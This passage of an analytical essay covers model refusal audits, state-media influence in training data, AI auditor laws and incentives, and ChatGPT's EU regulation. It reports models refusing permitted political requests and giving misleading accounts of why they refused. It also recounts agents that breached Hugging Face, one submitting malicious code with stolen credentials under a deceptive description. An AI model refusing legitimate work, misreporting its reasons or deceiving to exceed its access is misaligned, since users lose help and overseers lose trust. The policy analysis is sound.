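But many of the answers repeat each other. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping and granted all five about Donald Trump, so the last four answers in each set added almost no information. The roughly 400 answers about each place have the same problem. If something peculiar to Thailand makes models cautious, such as its well-known law against insulting the king, it can affect all 400. Asking 400 more questions about Thailand would measure Thailand better but would not show whether models treat restrictive countries this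 way in general. For that question, the sample is five restrictive places and five permissive ones.

Counting each place as one observation makes the range considerably wider. Calvert notes that models refused 45% of the requests about China. They refused about 24% of those about Taiwan, compared with an average of 11% for the other four permissive places. Because places within each group differ so much, the margin of error is at least 10 points. The gap between the groups could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 points, and the range could be even wider.

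The gap is still unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose the laws made no difference and the label "restrictive" had been given to five of the ten places at random, which can be done in 252 ways. Four restrictive places had the highest refusal rates, Taiwan came fifth, and the last restrictive place came sixth. (CounterVortex lists the top four as China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia, which leaves Turkey sixth.) Only the actual labelling and the one that swaps Turkey for Taiwan give a gap at least this large. The probability is therefore 0.8%, or 1.6% if equally large gaps in the other direction also count.

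The Board's own analysis accounts for differences in typical refusal rates among places, models and targets. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. Odds are the ratio of refusals to acceptances, so this does not mean 8.6 times as many refusals. The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is a substantial difference. However, according to the appendix, the analysis estimates a single effect of restrictive laws for all ten models, and three of them showed almost no effect. A different set of ten models might have produced a noticeably different average.

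*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported a gap of similar size, which failed the same kind of random-label test. The study compared four Chinese-developed models with four American ones on political requests and on other harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused more, and their lead was 18.4 points larger on the political requests. But there are only 70 ways to label four of the eight models Chinese and four American, and about a quarter of them gave a result at least as large. The effect also disappeared when the researchers dropped two of the American models.

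### Opinions about governments

Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time both for places with permissive governments and for places with restrictive ones, and they refused more than 90% of requests involving violence for each group. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to say that a user should support a permissive government, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive one.

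These findings seem to conflict, and Llama 4 Maverick produced both. It never recommended supporting a restrictive government, yet it told users that there were no good reasons to protest against Xi or Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The models' answers often seemed to reflect concern for the user's safety. Of 232 answers that discouraged protest in restrictive places, 133 mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places. Even so, a plain "no" is a misleading answer to someone who asks whether there are good reasons to protest. Concern for safety also doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 took the Chinese authorities' side in all 60 of the opinions it gave about them.

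The evidence on opinions is weaker than the evidence on flyers and limericks. The Board reports six main statistical tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. A common correction for six tests requires a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) below about 0.008. The result for critical material easily meets this threshold, but the results for supporting a government (0.03) and protesting against one (0.02) do not. These two results also depend heavily on the few models that rarely refuse to give opinions.

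### Possible causes

The Board acknowledges that it cannot identify the cause of the pattern its audit found. A company might have agreed to a government's request, post-training might have made a model avoid anything that could endanger a user, or the model might have learned a government's view from its training data. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes that poor due diligence could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

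The wording of the flyer request makes wariness more plausible. It opened with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, and it did not mention Australia. A model could reasonably have concluded that the user was in Riyadh and might go to prison for the flyer. The Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a protest about China or Saudi Arabia, but it never requested a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. The limerick request is better evidence about people abroad because it did not suggest that the user was in danger. Most models refused it less often than the flyer.

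Taiwan's results suggest that the models don't simply follow local law. Taiwan does not punish this kind of criticism, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. Turkey does punish such criticism but drew fewer refusals than Taiwan. Perhaps these models learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of its dispute with China.

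A stronger test would change only the country. Liu and colleagues wrote requests about peaceful, lawful political activity and varied only the city names and the word for the government, so that each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the gathering would support the government. Earlier research found that China's social media censorship also suppresses organising more than criticism. But even Liu and colleagues' test cannot separate the effects of regulation, training data and a developer's caution.

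Of the possible causes, training data has the best direct evidence. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for the press. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with such text. That is only 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, but about 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the text.

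Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from the state material, which suggests that it was in their training data. To measure its effect, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on 6,400 scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time.

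Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. The study only partly explains the Board's results, because the Board tested the models in English, where the extra training had less effect, and mostly measured refusals rather than favourable answers.

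Still, the study shows how a government could influence a foreign model without contacting its developer. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence of governments doing this on purpose but expect some to try.

### What governments and companies disclose

If governments have asked companies to change their models' answers, the evidence is probably in official and company records. In 2026 the Board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. According to *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, by Board member Asare-Kyei (2026), the Board asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or models' responses, to have models produce or withhold particular information, or to have them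 promote or avoid particular opinions and factual claims.

No agency supplied the information. Most, including all those in Brazil and Germany, replied that they had no such records or no relevant policy. Britain's technology department refused because of the cost, then did not answer a narrower request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny that it held most of the information, citing national security and criminal investigations among other reasons. India's Election Commission refused, citing trade secrets and commercial confidence, and upheld its refusal on appeal. South Africa's communications department sent no formal response.

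Asare-Kyei writes that the requests "were all declined", but an agency that reports having no records may be telling the truth. The Election Commission's reply is the most suggestive, since an agency with no records would not normally need to protect trade secrets, though it may have cited them as a precaution. The Board also chose countries with usable freedom-of-information procedures, which included none of the five restrictive places in its audit, and an informal phone call might not have produced a record. The replies are therefore very weak evidence about whether governments are pressing AI companies.

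Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are involved. OpenAI also publishes its policy on government requests to remove or restrict content, which states that it may inform users unless the law forbids it. But a count of requests for user data would not include a demand to soften a model's answers about a president, so the public cannot tell whether a company has received such demands or how it responded.

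Demands for user data can also affect speech, an issue discussed at a recent meeting of the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) explains that police can ask an AI company to identify whoever typed a particular prompt. In one American case, a suspect shared prompts with an undercover officer, and investigators used them to seek the identity behind a ChatGPT account. That request was narrow and concerned child safety, but Abdalla warns that governments could misuse the technique. If officials could get the names of everyone who requested a flyer against the president, people might stop asking for one, even if the model would write it.

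### Telling users why a model refused

The Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model at any stage, from training to deployment. It also wants them to publish policies for demands that conflict with international human rights law, and to tell businesses that build on their models how they approach risk. Users would get a notice naming the country and the restriction when a law, a company policy, a formal request or informal pressure had blocked or influenced an answer.

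In 2024, on the Board's advice, Meta began telling people why it had removed their posts, including when a government had requested the removal. Meta can do this because someone there decides to remove a post and the company can record the reason. An AI company could likewise explain refusals caused by a filter that blocks criticism of Thailand's king, or by a line in a system prompt. But if a model learned to avoid the subject from its training data, nobody decided that it should, and the company may not know why it refuses.

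The model's explanations for its refusals are also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer about Erdoğan, explaining that it did not target political figures, "regardless of country", but it made one about Trump every time. A notice that repeated the model's explanation would mislead users.

For learned refusals, it would be more useful for companies to run a test like the Board's before each release and publish the results by country. Users would then know about the pattern even if nobody could explain it, and outsiders could check whether the next version was better. Companies that quietly give in to informal pressure are unlikely to notify users.

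### The Board's independence and authority

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back, and trustees separate from the company decide how to spend it. However, the Board will presumably need more money from Meta eventually. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research, and the results give little reason to suspect favouritism, since Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had one of the largest gaps in the study. The Board also commissioned a review from Duco Advisors, a consultancy, but this is only a modest check because the Board chose the reviewer. The published prompts provide a better check, because anyone with API access can use them to repeat the test on newer models.

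The Board's ambitions may be a bigger source of bias than Meta's money. In *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Bell (2026) describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. Suzor calls for independent experts to assess AI companies continuously, work the Board could do itself. The Board therefore has an interest in finding that models need outside oversight, which is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the study. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports part of the Board's conclusion, but only for Chinese-developed models and requests about China.

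Meta must follow the Board's decisions about individual posts and respond to its policy recommendations. Other companies can ignore the Board. Tang reports that when the Associated Press asked several AI companies about the study, none replied immediately. The Board could not inspect training data or post-training guidelines, or make Anthropic explain why Claude was so reluctant to criticise Taiwan's government. An auditor would need access to the company's records to find out.

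## California's certified AI auditors and the problem of who pays the auditor

An auditor with access to a company's records could learn more than the Oversight Board did from models' answers alone, but someone has to decide who is qualified, what they may see and who pays them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that deal with parts of this problem. SB 813 lets the state approve private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Newsom said in a statement that recent incidents had reinforced the need for safeguards (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

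### How the two laws work

The first law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets California's Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, approve auditors. The agency must publish its criteria and application procedure by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a working AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses.

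The law leaves applicants to propose how to measure "the risks posed by an AI system or model" and does not list what an approved organization has to check. It separately defines a "covered AI audit" as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, the main such law is SB 53, from 2025, which requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An organization can win approval without doing compliance audits.

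No developer has to hire an approved organization, and the legal benefit of doing so is small. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under a standard the agency identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit in its defense, but the injured person can still argue that it was a poor one.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an approval. The grounds it must consider include false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organization's integrity, objectivity or competence. Approved organizations report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and relevant changes in their governance and funding, but they may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material. The law does not require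 these reports to include findings about any model. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after approval, so if the agency uses all the time it has, no reports will be available before 2029.

AB 1405 is stricter than SB 813 in one respect, because an auditor removed from its register could not sell compliance audits in California, whereas an organization that lost its SB 813 approval could still conduct audits. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

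The register's rules on independence became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, plus a general ban on interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. An auditor might therefore be free to discuss a job with a company within days of signing its audit report.

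SB 813 changed even more between versions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* analyses a 2025 version that would have given developers an "immunity shield" against injury claims if a private certifier had approved their models. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill, though they usually want opposite things from liability law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records another version, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

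This kind of legal protection gives developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier, because a certificate protects them equally in court whether or not the assessment was thorough. The final law made an audit only one piece of evidence, which removed most of that incentive but also the main reason for developers to pay for an audit.

The legislature also dropped a plan for a new state commission. According to a mid-2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum based on California law and an advanced set based on emerging best practice. The final law has no such tiers and leaves much of that work to groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

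California has therefore prepared for audits that it does not yet require. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit." If she is right, the audits will start before California's deadline for deciding who is fit to do them.

### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which also deals with catastrophic risks, requires one. The Illinois law also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party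 audits*. If these rules work, they will give the public some information about particular companies, which SB 813 does not promise to do.

Virginia has taken the smallest step. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only requires the commission to evaluate the "feasibility and impact" of a framework for licensing auditors, so the commission could conclude that the state should not have one. The Transparency Coalition, which advises legislators on such bills, instead says that the legislature directed the commission to recommend how to license auditors.

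### A fuller design for private audits under public supervision

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. It proposes that outside experts verify companies' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with regulations, industry standards and the companies' own policies. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company before release, and because a good test result means little if managers can ignore it.

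They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information and covers risks across the company, with less reliance on the company's word.
- **Level 3** takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
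- **Level 4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An investor who reads that a company "passed an audit" would need to know which level it passed, because a company might well succeed in misleading its auditor at the first level.

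The access they have in mind goes far beyond an API account. It includes a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

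A conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days, so the plan combines occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour through its API. Findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held. SB 813 has no comparable rule, although the agency could add one to its criteria.

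Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to relying on government inspectors alone because they doubt that governments will have the necessary expertise, staff and speed. Private bodies can pay more and hire faster, and several can try different methods. The events of 2026 suggest a reason beyond competence. A government that employed all the auditors would have permanent access to information inside every developer, and it could easily use a hostile finding as a pretext to punish a company that had refused a demand.

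Private auditors still need supervision, and here the plan follows American accounting. After fraud at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board is a non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its standards. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* cites the same history, along with the safety mark that the testing company UL puts on toasters, to argue that markets can come to depend on certified outsiders.

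The accounting model is not fully protected from the state either. Congress allowed the SEC to remove the board's members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. An AI version of the board would probably have the same weakness. California's agency answers to a governor, and the state government is also a customer of AI companies. Fox-Sowell notes that state agencies have gained access to Claude. An official could try to protect a favoured supplier, or harm another, through the choice of auditors.

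*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and Fathom. These organisations assess AI systems, might do so, or campaign for others to do so, which gives them an interest in the paper's conclusions. According to a disclaimer, authorship does not mean agreement with every claim. A good plan would be hard to write without people who have assessed AI systems, but it is reasonable to be more sceptical of the paper's view that the world needs many more auditors than of its account of what auditors need to see.

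### What the developer's money buys

Ordinarily, a company chooses its auditor and pays the bill. SB 813 permits this, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the audit's result. That rule prevents crude bribes, but a company that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Suppose an auditor earns $6 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. The contract is lawful because no payment depends on a finding, but the $30 million depends on keeping the developer satisfied. If the auditor discovers that managers ignored a serious warning before a release, it can report this plainly and risk losing the contract, or describe the failure as "an opportunity to strengthen governance" and probably keep it. This pressure exists even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat. The developer can also see which auditors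 have been strict with its rivals and avoid hiring them.

On the other hand, concern for its reputation gives an auditor a strong reason to be careful, because it might lose every other client by missing one scandal. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. But Andersen had the same reason to be careful and approved the books anyway. An auditor's reputation also suffers only if someone discovers the failure, which is less likely when the evidence is in an AI company's confidential records.

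An assessor can depend on a developer without charging it a fee. In 2026, for example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to breach Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry used about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided for free. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, because there was far too much material for people to read.

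Credits give an auditor only a weak incentive to favor the company, and METR could not pay salaries with them. It is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. METR depended on OpenAI more for access. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises, but invited the investigators back twice when their data turned out to be inadequate. They had a fixed list of questions about one week's activity. They could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers as well. OpenAI could also decline to invite METR next time.

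Using a related model caused a separate problem. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had the episode checked again, the second analysis suggested the first might have been too harsh. METR found no specific evidence that either analysis deliberately played down the deception, but an investigator with its own budget could more easily have had an unrelated model read the same transcripts.

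METR reported these limits itself and published details embarrassing to OpenAI. So the inquiry was far better than a company's own account, and probably honest, but OpenAI had set its scope.

### Ways to separate the auditor from the client

Every developer above a certain size could pay a levy into a common fund, which would then pay the auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for independent funding because many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. With money from a levy, METR could have bought its own credits from any supplier, or rented computers and run an open-weight model on them. Running its own model would also have avoided sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a rival. But a levy does little if each developer still picks its auditor, because the auditor still relies on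 the developer for work.

The best evidence for having a regulator assign auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In a two-year experiment, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported many factories as just within the legal limit when they were above it. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and their factories then polluted less.

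The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effects of the assignment, the fund and the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging an AI company's safety culture. Even so, the experiment addressed the same problem of who pays the auditor, and its evidence is stronger than any we have about AI audits.

Assigning auditors to companies creates a risk of state control that the experiment did not test. An official could assign a strict auditor to a company that has criticised the president and a lenient one to a donor. Drawing auditors at random from a list of qualified candidates, as in Gujarat, would largely prevent this. Officials would still control who got onto the list, so the criteria California is about to write matter.

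The European Union makes large listed companies change their accounting firm, normally after ten years. A fresh auditor is less attached to the client and may notice what the previous one overlooked. But few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so each might expect to return in a few years and would have reason not to offend it. A new team also has to learn how the company and its systems work, which may take a year. Rotating individual auditors seems more useful than rotating firms, at least until there are more audit firms.

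**Liability.** If people injured by a model could sue an auditor that had negligently approved it, lenient audits would become expensive for the auditor. This would work best for large firms with insurance. A small non-profit could not pay the damages from a catastrophe and might simply stop auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting good-faith auditors who follow established practice, while making sure someone is still liable. SB 813 does not create a new claim against auditors.

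A levy combined with random assignment would most directly address the $30 million problem. Neither measure would have given METR the missing model, the other weeks of activity or the right to ask its own questions. To get these, an auditor needs access that a company cannot withdraw when it dislikes a finding, and only a statute can guarantee that.

Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, the kind of rule that AB 1405 seems to have lost. However, the credits of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, show how few people have the skills for this work. Of those who wrote or advised on it, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's emergency services office. None of these moves is improper, but a strict 12-month bar would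 keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing, at least until there are more of them.

### Whether audits would protect the public

Even an independent audit can be useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires bias audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change much. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18.

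A second criticism is that the tests are poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and broaden the expertise involved. But it points out that tests often don't measure what they are meant to, that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that experts disagree about which risks matter. A certificate based on such tests could give people more confidence than the evidence supports.

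*Frontier AI Auditing* answers part of this. Its list of risks includes addiction and self-harm as well as cyberattacks, auditors could choose their own measures rather than accept the company's, and the assurance levels are meant to stop a shallow audit from passing for a deep one. Singer and colleagues reply instead that AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may be wrong within a year, so a law like SB 53 should first produce evidence. On that view, even an imperfect audit is worthwhile because legislators can use it to decide what to require next.

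That reply is convincing as long as someone outside the company can read the evidence. It applies better to Illinois, which has rules on publication, than to SB 813, whose annual reports cover auditors' methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's worry about protecting companies was most justified for the 2025 versions of the bill. The final law gives a developer an argument to use in court, which a judge or jury can reject.

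### A federal agency, an industry body and the White House agreement

Two AI company leaders have proposed national alternatives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that would regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, and could block a model that fails independent safety tests. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, favours an industry self-regulator.

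The agency could block a release, as the FAA can by withholding the certificate an aircraft maker needs to sell a new design. No auditor under SB 813 has that power. But an agency would not automatically solve the problem of who pays the auditor. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work, and after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators found that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest. An AI agency would be tempted to do the same, because the developers employ most of the experts. It would also concentrate the power to delay a release in one federal office, and the Trump administration has already used export controls and informal requests in a way that approached a licensing system.

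A self-regulator could hire experts at industry salaries and act without waiting for Congress. The best-known American example is FINRA, which the securities industry funds and which can fine or expel brokers. It has some force because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it and the SEC approves its rules. Without compulsory membership and a public supervisor, an AI self-regulator would have little force, because developers could leave when it found fault with them. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the largest might also dominate it and write rules that newcomers could not afford to meet.

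The Trump administration has chosen something weaker than either. On 3 December 2026, the White House published deadlines for promises that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had made in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the terms. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting where an independent board committee reviews compliance.

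Oddly, the voluntary agreement has companies hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards in place, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will audit against. The companies also write those standards themselves. They promise to hire an auditor, but Stan notes that the agreement sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on December 31, begin the audit in the summer and still comply. The dated commitments do not specify what the auditor may see, whether the public will learn the results, or what happens if the results are bad.

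The agreement commits several rivals to the same step within a month, faster than state laws could have. A company that publicly promises an auditor and then hires none will be embarrassed. But the companies choose and presumably pay the auditors, so the agreement barely reduces their control over the audit.

It may also give officials informal influence. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that negotiated the dates. Its vice-chairs include Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. An executive might well ask them which auditors they would find acceptable. Nothing suggests this has happened, but without published criteria for choosing an auditor, outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

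### Political steering and secret loyalties

State laws that regulate frontier developers mainly address catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A compliance audit based on it would not cover a system prompt that gave one side of a referendum a single short line, or a federal official's lawful request for that line.

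SB 813 is broader on paper, because the word "risks" has no such limit. An applicant could propose to test models for political slant, and the agency could approve the proposal. One of the 2025 versions required certifiers to plan for "malign persuasion", alongside cyberattacks and weapons, but the final law names no particular risk. Developers also don't have to hire anyone, and a developer that was steering its model politically would be unlikely to volunteer for a test of political slant.

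Even *Frontier AI Auditing* does not clearly cover a slant that a company's owner ordered. Its four categories are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction. The slant would be intentional, and the paper's example of misuse is a cyberattack. The automatic monitoring it recommends might record the Wednesday-night change to answers about the imagined referendum within hours, but the auditor would have no clear reason to report it.

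One defence of the gap is that auditors can agree that a model should not help make a nerve agent, but would not agree on what counts as a neutral answer about abortion. If state-approved auditors judged neutrality, a governor could eventually influence what counted as neutral. That is a good reason not to have approved auditors judge political answers, but it doesn't apply to checking facts about the company's conduct. An auditor could confirm that the published system prompt is the one in use, list every change to it with the name of the person who approved it, and report whether any government had asked for a change. Outsiders cannot verify any of this for Grok. With these facts, readers of the audit could judge the politics for themselves.

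Secret loyalties are closer to what these schemes already cover. If someone covertly trained a model to serve them, it could cause a catastrophe, and the company would want to find out if a rogue employee had done it. An auditor with Level 2 access might notice a training run that no project accounts for, or data whose origin nobody could explain. But if the chief executive had ordered the training, they might also control the records, the staff the auditor interviews and the auditor's next contract. Only a Level 4 audit is meant to rule out that kind of deception, and nobody yet knows how to carry one out.

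## The EU's Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

American laws on AI audits mainly concern catastrophes, and none clearly requires anyone to check how a chatbot affects an election. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on how online services handle content, will soon require such checks for ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. The designation is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the law's strictest rules, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

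### How a law on search engines reached a chatbot

The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI has to publish a figure for ChatGPT's search function every six months:

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
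| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | about 159 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest appears in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. These figures exclude people who used ChatGPT without its search function, and OpenAI counts the users itself.

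ChatGPT was clearly large enough for designation by October 2025, but the Commission took another ten months to decide. In February 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen was still aiming to finish by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). The hard part was deciding which category of service ChatGPT belonged to. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* quotes the law professor Joan Barata, who doubted that it fitted any of the law's main types.

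Under the DSA, a search engine must be able to search "in principle, all websites" for whatever a person asks, but its results can take any form. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall arguing in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access, that this definition should apply to it. ChatGPT now searches the web automatically when a question needs it and links to its sources in the answer. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and that OpenAI did not contest this.

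The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Platforms enjoy a "safe harbour" from liability for what their users upload. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that extending this protection to a chatbot would imply that the model's words come from someone else. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had argued for treating ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, partly because it hosts custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users configure and share.

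Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine may leave much of it outside the DSA. In Stan's example, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI might have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system" of the search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that a model answering from memory does the same job as a search engine.

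The broader readings make more sense for political questions. Users do not choose when ChatGPT searches, so under the narrow reading, their legal protection would depend on whether the software ran a search. A slant from post-training would also affect answers with or without a search. The Convovo study of American races concluded that GPT's preference for Democrats was largely in its weights, and a rule that covered only retrieval would miss the main cause of such a preference.

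### What OpenAI will have to do

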